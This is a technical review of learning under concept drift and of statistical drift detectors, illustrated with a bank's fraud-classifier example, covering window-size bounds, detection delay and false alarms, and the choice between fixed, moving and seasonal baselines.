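A rough argument gives the form of this limit. Learning a fixed rule to within error ε from noise-free labels takes about d/ε examples. While those examples arrive, the correct rule can drift by dΔ/ε. To keep that drift below ε, Δ must be below about ε²/d. A bank that wants to halve its error can tolerate only a quarter as much drift per example.

Helmbold and Long used an example about water trucks to show that no algorithm can do much better. A truck drives slowly down a dusty road, either spraying water or empty. Every minute somebody picks a random point on the road, and the learner has to predict whether it is wet. Points ahead of the truck are dry, but the first time a point behind the truck comes up, the learner can only guess. With many trucks on many roads, the learner has to guess once for each. The same argument applies to linear classifiers and box-shaped rules.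 Even with unlimited computing power, no learner can handle drift above a constant times ε²/k, where k is the number of features.

Real labels are rarely free of noise, and the inputs usually drift too. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, allowed both. They kept the assumption of independent examples and measured drift by discrepancy, the largest change in expected loss for any rule in the class. If the discrepancy between consecutive steps is at most Δ, a learner that minimises its loss on the last m examples has an excess error of at most about

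a√(d/m) + (m + 1)Δ

where a is a constant. Excess error is the error beyond that of the best rule in the class for the current distribution. This is the moving-average problem again, with √(d/m) for the noise and mΔ for the lag. The best m is of order (d/Δ²)^(1/3), and the excess error is then of order (dΔ)^(1/3). Barve and Long had already proved that this rate cannot be improved in general.

Noisy labels make drift much harder to follow, because the learner needs more data to average out the noise and the concept drifts further in the meantime. For d = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, ignoring constants and logarithms, the best window with noise-free labels is about 320 examples and the error is about 3%. With arbitrary noise, the best window is 1,000 examples and the excess error is 10%.

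Discrepancy, unlike total variation distance, stays small when the drift is harmless. In an example from Mohri and Muñoz Medina, the inputs fill a tall rectangle that slides vertically, while every rule in the class depends only on horizontal position. The old and new distributions barely overlap, yet the discrepancy is zero, so the learner can keep using all its old data.

Computing time also matters. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies labels that are wrong with a probability that varies between inputs but always stays below some limit under one half. With unlimited computation, the best excess error under this noise is of order √(dΔ), up to logarithmic factors, the same as for noise-free labels. The paper's fast algorithm for linear classifiers refits on blocks of about Δ^(−2/3) log(1/Δ) examples, and its error grows as Δ^(1/3).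 The paper also gives evidence, conditional on an unproved conjecture, that no fast algorithm can improve on that exponent.

Helmbold and Long wondered whether gradually decreasing weights would do much better than a sharp cut-off. For a steadily drifting average, EWMA weights and a sharp cut-off give equal errors. Mohri and Muñoz Medina proposed weights that depend on the discrepancy between each past distribution and the current one. In their simulations, these weights beat both an average of all past models and an average of the last 100, but they gave the algorithm the true discrepancies, which a bank would have to estimate. In *Experiments with Two Approaches for Tracking Drifting Concepts*, Koychev (2007) used both weights that decline with age and a window whose length the learner optimises after detecting a change.

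These bounds cover the worst drift that the assumptions allow, and their constants are too loose for choosing a window size. They are more useful for scaling a window that already works. The second bound implies, for example, that a model with eight times the VC dimension needs about twice as much history.

### The best window for an abrupt change

Steady drift is only one pattern. Kuncheva and Žliobaitė (2009), in *On the Window Size for Classification in Changing Environments*, analysed a single abrupt change within a period of T examples. The learner retrains at every step on the last N examples. Its error has a floor ε that no amount of data removes, plus a penalty of 2f/N for having so few examples, where f depends on the classifier and the data. When the concept changes, the error jumps by J and then falls back roughly in a straight line over the next N steps. The average error over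 the period is therefore about

ε + 2f/N + NJ/(2T)

and the best window is

N = 2√(Tf/J)

The formula assumes that examples are independent, that the two classes are equally common, and that a change moves both classes together, leaving the problem as hard as before. If there is no change, J is zero and the best window is infinite, so it would be best to retrain on all past data.

In the worked example, each class has a single feature with a normal distribution of variance 1, the class means are one unit apart, and both means shift by one unit over 200 examples. The formula gives a window of N = 22 examples, and a more exact calculation gives 26. The window size doesn't matter very much here, because by the formula the average error is 31.6% at N = 22 and 32.7% at either N = 5 or N = 100. Most of the error comes from the overlap between the classes, which no window can remove.

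Kuncheva and Žliobaitė turned the formula into a method called Resize, which recalculates the window after every example. They tested it on the Electricity data, where the task is to predict whether the price in New South Wales is above its average over the previous 24 hours. Because neighbouring labels are so alike, they kept only some of the records to make the task harder. When they kept every tenth record, Resize with a simple classifier had an error of 38.1%, compared with 36.2% for a fixed window of 100 and 44.3% for a window of 1. When they kept every second record, the error was 30.9% for Resize and 20.7% for a window of 1.

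A window of 1 contains one label, so this classifier repeats that label, making it a no-change classifier. It won by ten percentage points because of temporal dependence, which the formula assumes is absent. Resize still did better overall than most fixed windows across four types of classifier, and it needs no tuning. A short optimal window is therefore not necessarily evidence of fast drift, since dependence between neighbouring examples can also favour one.

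More recent experiments with neural networks show the same trade-off. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) compared training windows of 100 to 2,000 examples. After a drift, the model with the largest window adapted more slowly than the one with the smallest, but it ended up more accurate. The paper's proposed system avoids choosing a single window size by combining models whose windows range from 1,000 to 3,000 examples.

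### Choosing the window without knowing the drift rate

All the formulas so far need a number that the bank doesn't have, such as δ, Δ or J. The drift is hard to estimate directly because each distribution may supply only one example before it changes.

*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives an algorithm that chooses how many recent examples to train on without knowing how far the older data have drifted from the present. It starts with the latest example and keeps doubling the window. At each stage, it compares each rule's average loss on the last r examples with its average loss on the last 2r, and finds the largest difference. If that difference is at most four times a bound on the sampling error, the algorithm doubles the window and continues. Otherwise it stops and trains on the last r examples. This test uses the data to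 judge whether doubling the window would add more drift error than it removes in noise.

Mazzetto and Upfal assumed that the examples are independent and that the learner can compute the largest difference over the class. They proved that the resulting error is within a constant factor of

√(d/r) + (the largest drift from the present within the last r steps)

for the best possible r, apart from a very small logarithmic term. If each step drifts by at most Δ, this gives the familiar rate of (dΔ)^(1/3) without anyone supplying Δ. If nothing drifts, the window grows to more than half of the data, and the error bound is of nearly the same order as for training on all of it. They also proved a matching lower bound, so no method can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

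The adaptive method has a larger advantage when a concept moves back and forth. Suppose the concept changes by Δ = 0.001 at every step but stays within 0.001 of its current position. A method given only Δ has to allow for steady movement in one direction, so it uses about 100 examples and its error bound is about 0.1, ignoring constants. The adaptive method can use far more of the history, and with enough data its error bound falls to around 0.001.

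The constant factor in the guarantee can still allow a large error, though. For example, the bank could apply the doubling rule to its average payment with σ = 1 and δ = 0.01, using σ/√r as the bound on the sampling error, which is smaller than the paper's bound. At r = 64, the averages over 64 and 128 days differ by about 0.32, below the threshold of 0.5, so the window doubles. At r = 128, the difference is about 0.64 and the threshold is 0.35, so the rule stops at 128 days. The typical error is then 64p, compared with 23p for the best window of 27 days. This is consistent with the guarantee, but the error is too large for the average to be much use to the bank.

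*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) applies a similar idea to estimating a model's current error from past losses. For every window length, the method estimates the noise from the sample variance, and the bias by checking whether the window's average differs from the averages of shorter windows by more than noise can explain. It then chooses the length with the smallest sum of noise and bias. Up to logarithmic factors, the result is as accurate as the best fixed window. If the last change came K periods ago, the method does about as well as it would if K were known and it used exactly K periods. Under steady drift, it matches the window of order Δ^(−2/3) and the error of order Δ^(1/3) from the moving-average calculation. To compare two models, it averages the difference between their losses, which may be stable even when both losses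 are drifting.

Other researchers have extended the approach to different tasks. *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2023) chooses how much history to use by testing whether adding older data does harm. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (2024) selects a window for estimating quantiles and obtains the same two exponents. A forecaster can use these quantiles to put a range around a prediction. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) estimates the sampling error from the data instead of using a worst-case bound, which addresses one source of the loose constants.

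All these methods look for a recent stretch in which the quantity of interest is nearly constant, which works poorly if the quantity is always changing. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the window with wavelets, which describe a history as a sum of short patterns at different time scales. The method shrinks every pattern's contribution, removes those small enough to be noise, and uses the latest value of what remains as its estimate. With step-shaped wavelets, it matches Mazzetto and Upfal's guarantee up to a logarithmic factor and needs one training run, while theirs needs a number that grows with the logarithm of the history's length. Smoother wavelets can also track curved trends.

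Baby and colleagues compared the methods on a smooth signal that oscillates at a changing speed. At the lowest noise level, the mean squared error was 0.51 for Mazzetto and Upfal's method, 0.07 for step-shaped wavelets and 0.007 for smooth wavelets. The error of 0.51 hardly changed when the noise increased fivefold, which suggests that most of it came from windows that were too long and lagged behind the signal. Baby and colleagues used the constants recommended by the theory, since it is unclear how to tune them on a live stream. On a signal with flat stretches and sudden jumps, and with the noise level unknown, the methods' errors were much closer, and Mazzetto and Upfal's adaptive windows did slightly better than wavelets when the noise was high.

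They also used apartment sales in Dubai over 192 months to test how well each method chooses among price models trained on different amounts of history. When only 1% of the data was available for comparing the models, step-shaped wavelets gave a squared error about 9% lower than Han and colleagues' adaptive window did. With 5% available, the adaptive window was about 2% better.

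## How do detectors compare recent data with a historical baseline?

A drift detector computes a statistic that compares recent data with its baseline, and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a threshold. Detectors differ mainly in what they store, which affects how quickly they detect a change and how often they raise false alarms.

Most detectors monitor a classifier's errors. They receive a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each right one, so they work with any classifier but must wait for labels. In the worked examples below, the classifier's error rate is 10% until a real drift abruptly raises it to 20%. The classifier is fixed, because further learning would also change its error rate.

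### DDM and the best record so far

João Gama and three co-authors published DDM, the Drift Detection Method, in 2004. It keeps a running error rate p_i over all i examples since the last reset, together with its standard error:

s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i)

The baseline consists of p_min and s_min, the values of p_i and s_i when their sum was lowest. When p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2s_min, DDM gives a warning and starts storing examples. When it reaches p_min + 3s_min, DDM raises an alarm, the system trains a new classifier on the stored examples, and all counts reset to zero. The settings are the multipliers 2 and 3 and the minimum number of examples before the first test, usually 30.

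Suppose the error rate jumps to 20% after 1,000 examples. At that point s_min is about 0.0095, so the alarm level is 0.1 + 3 × 0.0095, or about 0.1285. Ignoring random fluctuation, DDM reaches this level after roughly 240 more examples, when the classifier has made 148 errors in 1,240 predictions. If the jump comes after 10,000 examples, s_min is 0.003 and the alarm level is only 0.109, but DDM takes roughly 640 more examples to reach it.

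The delay is longer because p_i averages over the whole record, which dilutes the new errors. After n examples, k new ones raise the average by about 0.1k/n. An alarm requires a rise of about 2s_min, or 0.6/√n, so the delay is about 6√n when n is large. After 100,000 stable examples, it would be about 1,900. RDDM, a 2017 variant, limits the delay by discarding the oldest results when a stable period becomes very long.

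A longer record helps detect small changes. If the error rate rises only to 11%, the alarm takes about 29,000 examples to trigger after a record of 10,000 examples. After a record of 1,000, the expected statistic never reaches the alarm threshold of nearly 13%, because the average error rate levels off at 11%.

DDM is also unreliable near the start. With an error rate of 10%, there is a 4% chance that the first 30 predictions are all correct. In that case p_min and s_min are both zero, and the next wrong prediction sets off an alarm.

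A variant called EDDM measures the distance between consecutive errors instead of their frequency. As Khan and Sadaoui describe it, the baseline is the highest value so far of the average distance plus two standard deviations. EDDM gives a warning when the current value falls below 95% of that maximum and an alarm when it falls below 90%. Khan and Sadaoui recommend EDDM for gradual changes and DDM for sudden ones, but note that EDDM is sensitive to noise. This may be because its thresholds don't depend on the number of examples. A fall to 90% corresponds to a rise in the error rate from 10% to about 11%, which after 1,000 examples is only about one standard error and can easily happen by chance.

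### EWMA charts

An EWMA chart avoids dilution by keeping two averages of the same errors. Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, adapted the method from industrial quality control. The baseline p̂ is the plain average of all errors since the last reset. The other average, Z, is an EWMA with λ = 0.2, which has the same variance as a moving average over nine examples. After a change, Z moves quickly while p̂ stays close to the old error rate. The chart raises an alarm when

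Z > p̂ + Lσ_Z

where σ_Z is the standard deviation of Z. After the first few examples, it is close to

σ_Z = √(p̂(1 − p̂) λ/(2 − λ))

The control limit L determines how often false alarms occur. Ross and colleagues used simulations to find the value of L that gives a chosen average time between false alarms at each error rate, and fitted polynomials to the results. The detector uses these polynomials to update L whenever p̂ changes, which keeps the rate of false alarms roughly constant as the record grows.

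For an error rate of 10% and one false alarm per 400 examples, their polynomial gives L = 3.36. Since σ_Z is 0.1, the alarm level is about 0.44, and three wrong predictions in a row are always enough to exceed it. If the error rate jumps to 20%, the average delay is about 40 examples and hardly depends on the length of the record. However, at 10% error, the published polynomial for one false alarm per 1,000 examples gives a smaller L than the one for one per 100. This cannot be right, so it would be safer to repeat the simulation than to rely on the polynomials.

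Ross and colleagues add a warning level at half the control limit. The system stores examples after a warning, uses them to retrain the classifier if an alarm follows, and discards them if Z falls back below the warning level.

### CUSUM and Page-Hinkley

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, also comes from quality control. It adds up the amount by which errors exceed a baseline rate μ₀, minus a small tolerance c, and never lets the total fall below zero:

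G_t = max(0, G_(t−1) + x_t − μ₀ − c)

Here x_t is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The detector raises an alarm when G exceeds a threshold H. With μ₀ = 0.10, c = 0.05 and H = 10, G tends to fall by 0.05 per example while the error rate is 10%, so it stays near zero. If the error rate rises to 20%, G grows by 0.05 per example on average and reaches 10 after about 200 examples.

The delay is proportional to the threshold H, while the average time between false alarms grows exponentially with H. Halving H to 5 would therefore cut the delay to about 100 examples but make false alarms about 80 times as frequent.

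CUSUM in this form requires the bank to know the normal error rate, μ₀. The Page-Hinkley test instead estimates it with the running mean of all errors so far. At each step, the test subtracts the running mean and the tolerance from x_t and adds the result to a total. It raises an alarm when the current total exceeds the lowest total so far by more than H.

Because the running mean includes errors made after the change, it slowly rises towards the new rate. With the same settings as before, the expected delay is about 260 examples after a record of 1,000 examples and about 200 after a record of 10,000. A longer record therefore makes Page-Hinkley faster, whereas it makes DDM slower. With fewer than about 500 examples before the change, the running mean rises so quickly that the expected total never reaches 10.

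### ADWIN

ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, compares a baseline with recent data without fixing the boundary between them in advance. It keeps a window of recent values and considers many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, ADWIN raises an alarm and drops the oldest values until no split shows a significant difference. The remaining values become the baseline for later comparisons.

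The version that people normally use has the cut threshold

ε = √((2/m) σ² ln(2/α′)) + (2/(3m)) ln(2/α′)

where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, σ² is the variance of the values in the window, and α′ = α/ln n for a window of n values. The one important setting is α, which controls false alarms, and 0.002 is a common choice. The threshold is high when either part is short, so a few unlucky predictions at the end of the window cannot easily set off an alarm.

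With α = 0.002, the expected delay is about 450 examples after a record of 1,000 and 290 after a record of 10,000. A stricter version of the threshold guarantees that the chance of a false alarm at any step is at most α if the true average is constant and the values are independent, but it would lengthen the delays to about 4,200 and 920 examples respectively.

ADWIN groups old values into blocks of increasing size and stores only a summary of each block, so its memory use grows logarithmically with the window length.

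The table gives the approximate number of examples each detector needs to notice the jump from 10% to 20%.

| Detector | Delay after 1,000 examples | Delay after 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| DDM | 240 | 640 |
| EWMA chart, one false alarm per 400 | 40 | 40 |
| CUSUM with a known error rate | 200 | 200 |
| Page-Hinkley | 260 | 200 |
| ADWIN, usual version | 450 | 290 |

Comparing the two columns shows that only DDM becomes slower as the record grows, because it is the only detector with neither a separate measure of recent errors nor a running total that restarts. The figures cannot be used to rank the detectors, because the settings allow very different numbers of false alarms. An EWMA chart with this setting, for example, would produce about 25 false alarms in 10,000 stable examples, so it would rarely build up such a long record.

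### Using the classifier's confidence as well as its errors

A classifier may become less certain before it makes more mistakes. Suppose it used to give genuine payments a 90% probability of being genuine and now gives them 60%. It still labels them correctly, so a detector that measures only errors detects no change.

*Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents PUDD, a detector designed for this situation. Its index is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. In the example, the index rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Although the index measures uncertainty, PUDD needs labels, as DDM does, to identify the correct class.

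PUDD stores the index values since the last drift and tries every way of splitting them into an older and a newer part. For each split, it makes a histogram of the two parts. One bin holds all the wrong predictions, and a clustering algorithm divides the correct ones into further bins. A chi-square test then checks whether the proportions in the bins differ between the parts by more than chance would explain. If the smallest p-value is below a threshold, PUDD raises an alarm and discards the data from before the drift.

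The paper proves that two windows with identical histograms must have the same error rate, because one of the bins counts the errors. It also proves that windows with equal error rates can have different histograms. It concludes from these results that the index is at least as sensitive as the error rate.

That conclusion does not hold for finite samples. Suppose the error rate rises from 10% to 13% between two windows of 1,000 examples, while the correct predictions keep the same mix of confidence levels. A chi-square test with two bins, right and wrong, gives a p-value of about 0.04. Splitting the correct predictions across five bins leaves the test statistic unchanged but raises the p-value to about 0.49, because the statistic tends to be larger by chance when there are more bins. PUDD can therefore detect some changes that an error monitor would miss, but it may be slower to detect a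 simple rise in errors.

### Monitors that need no labels

A bank that waits a month for most of its labels may prefer to monitor the inputs. The simplest way is to test whether a sample of old values and a sample of new ones could come from the same distribution.

KSWIN does this for one variable at a time, such as payment amount. *From XAI to MLOps*, a 2024 paper on explaining drift, gives its steps. *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) starts with a sliding window of the last n values. The most recent r values form one sample, and r values chosen at random from the rest of the window form the baseline. KSWIN then computes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the two samples in the proportion of values below any given level. It raises an alarm when this distance exceeds a critical value, approximately

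√(ln(2/α)/r)

With r = 30 and α = 0.005, the critical value is about 0.45. If 50% of old payments were below £20, the proportion in the recent sample would have to rise to about 95% or fall to about 5% for the difference at £20 alone to cause an alarm. Larger samples can detect smaller changes but take longer to fill.

*Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams* (2020), which introduced KSWIN, acknowledges that random sampling can miss drift when two concepts keep alternating. Both samples may then contain the same mixture of the concepts, so the test finds no difference between them.

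D3, the Discriminative Drift Detector, checks many variables together by training a classifier to tell old examples from new ones. *SUDS* (2024) describes a window of w(1 + ρ) examples, of which the first w are the baseline and the last ρw are new. D3 labels the baseline examples 0 and the new ones 1, then trains a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, on these labels. Because the labels record only age, D3 needs no information about fraud. If the classifier can separate the two groups, the inputs have changed.

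D3 measures the separation by the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random new example higher than a random old one. An AUC of 0.5 means that the classifier cannot tell new examples from old ones, and D3 raises an alarm when the AUC exceeds a threshold such as 0.7. With w = 100 and ρ = 0.1, there are only 10 new examples, so the AUC could exceed 0.7 by chance about 2% of the time, even if D3 scores only examples that the classifier did not train on.

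D3 can detect only differences that its classifier can learn. Suppose large payments used to happen by day and small ones at night, and the pattern reverses while the overall distributions of amount and time each stay the same. Separate tests on amount and time would find nothing, and neither would logistic regression on the two variables, because it can only add their effects. A more flexible classifier could find the change. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) confirms in experiments that D3's performance depends heavily on the combination of classifier and dataset.

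IBDD, the image-based drift detector, treats a window of inputs as a grey-scale picture with a row for each example and a column for each feature. It stores the picture of a reference window and computes the mean squared difference between that picture and the current one. It raises an alarm if, for several steps in a row, this difference is outside limits based on earlier differences. The main settings are the window length and the number of steps. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) uses IBDD and D3 in its tests because they had done best in a recent benchmark.

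All these methods can raise alarms over changes that do not affect the classifier. To reduce these false alarms, *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) proposes MD3, which tracks the share of inputs in the region where the classifier is uncertain. A shift far from the decision boundary leaves this share unchanged and causes no alarm. In tests on ten datasets, MD3 raised far fewer false alarms than monitors of individual features and performed about as well as a detector with all the labels. However, it misses changes in regions where the classifier is confident, even if the classifier's predictions there are wrong.

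*STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) compares the deployed classifier, called the teacher, with a second model, called the student. The student trains on the teacher's training data, with the teacher's predictions in place of the true labels. During deployment, both models make a prediction for each new input, and a standard detector such as Page-Hinkley monitors how often they disagree. A rise in disagreement suggests that inputs are arriving in regions where the student had not learned to copy the teacher well. The method requires no labels beyond those in the initial training set.

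### Why inputs alone are not enough

STUDD's teacher and student models are both fixed, and each one's prediction depends only on the input. Their expected rate of disagreement therefore depends only on P(X), and it doesn't change if P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same. STUDD's design, however, is based on the hypothesis that a change in P(Y|X) will affect how often the two models agree.

The same argument applies to every monitor without labels. Such a monitor can only compute statistics from the inputs and a fixed model's outputs, and the distribution of any such statistic depends only on the distribution of the inputs. If the input distribution has not changed, the monitor is exactly as likely to raise an alarm after the drift as before it, and more data or a better test would not help. This is why payment counts could not reveal the fraudsters' move to domestic shops.

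*From XAI to MLOps* says that KSWIN assumes any change in P(X) will also change P(Y|X). That assumption often fails, and even where it holds, it does not help with changes in P(Y|X) alone.

In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled the data to remove any existing drift and then introduced changes at known points. One detector, ABCD(X), monitors only the inputs. Its average rank was 1.0 when they abruptly rearranged the features, but 13.1 when they gave all examples of one class a different label and left the inputs unchanged.

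Real drift often leaves some trace in the inputs, though. In the example where fraud doubled but the fraudsters' methods stayed the same, foreign payments rose from 10,000 to 10,171 a day. If payments were independent, the daily count would vary by about 95 by chance, so the rise would be hard to see in one day but clear within two weeks. In practice, ordinary changes in travel could easily hide it. An alarm from a label-free monitor is therefore most useful as a reason to get some labels early, for example by asking investigators to check a random sample of payments.

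### False alarms and delay

A false alarm is an alarm when no drift has occurred, and the detection delay is the number of examples between a drift and the alarm. Both measures are needed to judge a detector. A rule that raised an alarm every 400 examples, regardless of the data, would detect every drift with an average delay of 200. Because the EWMA chart in the table uses the data, it has a delay of about 40 with the same number of false alarms.

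Researchers often report the average time between false alarms, the average detection delay and the proportion of drifts missed. In their 2026 benchmark, Cerqueira and colleagues object that the first two depend on how long a stream is and how far apart its drifts are. They count an alarm as correct only if it comes between the start of a drift and a fixed deadline after the drift is complete. They express each delay as a fraction of the longest acceptable delay and average these fractions. The average covers only the drifts that the detector found, so a detector that found only one drift in ten, but found it immediately, would have a perfect score for delay. They therefore recommend reading the average together with the share of drifts found.

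The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how often real changes occur. Ross and colleagues tested this on artificial streams in which the two classes swapped labels partway through. On one stream, they used a nearest-neighbour classifier and compared an EWMA chart set to one false alarm per 100 examples with one set to one per 600. When the swap came after 50 examples, accuracy was 65% with the more sensitive chart and 61% with the other. When it came after 200 examples, accuracy was 72% and 73%, because there was more time for a false alarm from the sensitive chart to cause a good classifier to be discarded. Without a detector, accuracy was 54% and 57%, so using a detector mattered more here than which of the two settings was chosen.

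Repeated testing makes a false alarm much more likely than it is in a single test. If a test has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the bank runs it every day, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 97%, assuming the days are independent. If the bank tests 50 independent features a day, it has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm each day. Dividing the 1% by 50 would correct for the number of features, but each test would then need stronger evidence and take longer to detect a real change.

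PUDD tests many dividing points and uses the smallest p-value, which raises the chance of a false alarm. Lu and colleagues state that its threshold limits false alarms for each test separately, not for all of them together. ADWIN partly corrects for the number of splits by making its threshold stricter as the window grows. Even a correct limit for each step cannot prevent false alarms indefinitely on an endless stream, so the average time between false alarms is a more useful target than the chance of ever having one.

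Most of these calculations also assume that examples are independent. With the earlier labels, which repeat 90% of the time, a threshold calculated as three standard errors away is only one away, and the statistic exceeds it by chance about 16% of the time instead of 0.1%. Because fraud comes in bursts, the bank should set its threshold from stable periods in its own records instead of using the formula.

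Detector settings that work on one stream may not suit another. Ross and colleagues tuned a competing detector, which compares two classifiers trained on different amounts of history, to give one false alarm per 600 examples on one artificial dataset. With the same settings and classifier, it gave one per 285 examples on another.

### Thresholds that change after each alarm

Lu, Lu and colleagues argue in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) that a detector's threshold should depend on how the classifier's accuracy changes. They cite an earlier finding that different statistical tests lead to similar accuracy once researchers adjust the thresholds to make the tests equally sensitive. This suggests that the threshold may matter more than the choice of test.

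Two example streams prove that no fixed detection threshold is best in all cases. In the first, a new concept arrives and stays, so a sensitive threshold is best because it lets the classifier adapt immediately. In the second, the same new concept appears for a single example before the old one returns. A sensitive threshold then causes two unnecessary resets, and the classifier would have been more accurate if it had misclassified that one example without resetting. The two streams are identical when the new concept first appears, so no detector could determine which threshold to use. A similar argument shows that even perfect detection, with no delay and no false alarms, may not give the highest accuracy.

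A further theorem states that the best sequence of thresholds that can change is at least as good as the best fixed threshold. This is true almost by definition, because a fixed threshold is a sequence that never changes. The theorem concerns thresholds chosen after the whole stream is known, and does not show that any particular method can find them as the data arrive.

The paper's practical method, Dynamic Threshold Determination or DTD, tries to learn the threshold from the consequences of each alarm. It works on top of an existing detector and processes the stream in chunks. Suppose the threshold is 3.0, the detector's statistic was 2.4 on the previous chunk, and it is 3.2 on the current one. DTD does not commit to a new classifier immediately. It runs three candidates side by side over the next few chunks:

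| Candidate | What it assumes | New threshold if it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted on the previous chunk | The alarm came too late | 2.4 |
| Adapted on the current chunk | The alarm came at the right time | 3.0 |
| Not adapted | The alarm was false | Slightly above 3.2 |

The candidate with the highest average accuracy becomes the main classifier, and its threshold applies from then on. During the comparison, the system predicts with whichever candidate did best on the previous chunk. The comparison can last from one to ten chunks with little effect on accuracy, and the paper suggests three. Running three models roughly triples the computation during this period.

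DTD made the largest difference where the original detector was far too sensitive. In one test, a simple probabilistic classifier predicted delays from airline flight records. The HDDM-W detector, which compares weighted averages of errors, raised 36 alarms in 58 chunks, and accuracy was 48.6%, worse than random guessing. With DTD, it raised three alarms and accuracy was 58.3%. On an artificial dataset with a neural network, DTD raised accuracy with KSWIN from 77.7% to 94.1%.

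Most of the other gains were smaller, and some results got worse. On the airline data, with the same simple classifier but training only after alarms, the result for a related detector, HDDM-A, fell from 55.6% to 52.2%. Lu and colleagues attribute such losses to candidates that do well by chance during the short comparison.

The method also needs labels to score the candidates, even if the underlying detector does not, so a bank whose labels arrive a month late would have to wait more than a month to learn whether an alarm was justified. Another limit is that the method changes the threshold only after an alarm. If the threshold starts too high, or one misleading comparison raises it too far, the detector may miss later drifts and never get the evidence needed to lower the threshold.

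## Should the baseline stay fixed or move with the data?

A bank that monitors its classifier's error rate must choose which past data to compare it with. A fixed baseline comes from one period, such as the month after the bank installed the classifier. A moving baseline covers the most recent days or weeks, so it changes as new data arrive. A seasonal baseline comes from the same time of year in earlier years. A reset baseline stays fixed until an alarm, when the bank replaces it with one built from the latest data.

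### A slow rise in errors

Suppose the error rate starts at 5% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, and the bank sets its alarm at 3 points above the baseline. Ignoring noise, with a fixed baseline of 5%, the alarm goes off on day 30, when the error rate reaches 8%.

An EWMA baseline with λ = 0.05 rises with the error rate. Its data are 19 days old on average, so it eventually trails the error rate by a constant 1.9 points. That gap is too small to trigger the alarm, even when half of all predictions are wrong.

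| Day | Error rate | Points above fixed baseline | Points above EWMA baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 8% | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 11% | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 15% | 10.0 | 1.9 |

For a moving baseline to trail by 3 points here, its data would have to be 30 days old on average.

Some public-health systems leave a short gap between the baseline and the present. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* describes two versions of EARS, the Early Aberration Reporting System. C1 uses the seven values before the current one, while C2 skips two values and uses the seven before those. *Towards cross-lingual alerting for bursty epidemic events* calls this gap a "guard period". The gap keeps the first days of an outbreak from raising the baseline, but it does little against slow drift. In the bank's example, C1's baseline would trail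 by 0.4 points and C2's by 0.6.

Slow changes also made up most of the undetected events in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (2026), which tested a monitor on artificial sensor data. In the single-sensor tests, 61 events set off no detector, and 55 of these were slow changes that kept each reading close to its predicted value.

A fixed baseline will eventually reveal a steady rise, but perhaps too late. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) added a growing error to the sensor readings of simulated walking robots. The detectors compared a model's prediction errors with its errors from 300 clean steps at the start. As the drift got faster, the detection rate jumped from about 0% to about 100%. Hong describes slower drift as absorbed into normal variation, but each test ended at most 700 steps after the drift began, so the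 detectors may have needed more time to catch some of it. One fragile robot fell over about 25 steps into a moderate drift, before any detector reacted.

### When a fixed baseline is no longer useful

Suppose the bank also monitors the share of payments that go abroad, and the harmless increase in travel from the earlier example raises it permanently from 10% to 20%. With a fixed baseline of 10% and the same 3-point threshold, the alarm sounds every day from then on. The bank learns nothing from it after the first few days, and would not notice from the alarm if the share rose further to 25%. With the EWMA baseline, the alarm sounds for 23 days and then stops.

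Microsoft's *Understanding and adapting to data drift* lists unnecessary alerts among the drawbacks of monitoring inputs. A fixed baseline makes this worse by repeating the same alert indefinitely. However, it can require much less computing, which is partly why *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) uses one for an e-commerce benchmark.

A fixed baseline also has to come from a normal period, and there may not be one. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies language models that get worse as a conversation grows. The decline starts with the first turn, so it affects the data that should define normal behaviour. In one test, with thresholds set for a 5% chance of a false alarm, the best detector setting found only 6.7% of the changes. Removing the background decline did not fully solve the problem, as a CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o mini found only 6 of 18 drifts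 in Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 in Gemma 3 12B.

### The same period last year

If the bank compares December with November, holiday shopping will set off an alarm every year. Comparing December with previous Decembers avoids this. Health departments have used the same approach for decades because many diseases are seasonal.

Levin-Rector, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Refining Historical Limits Method to Improve Disease Cluster Detection*, examined New York City's system, which compares the number of cases in the last four weeks with 15 earlier counts. There are three from each of the past five years, covering the same four weeks, the four weeks before and the four weeks after. The system signals a possible outbreak if the current count is more than two standard deviations above the average of those 15.

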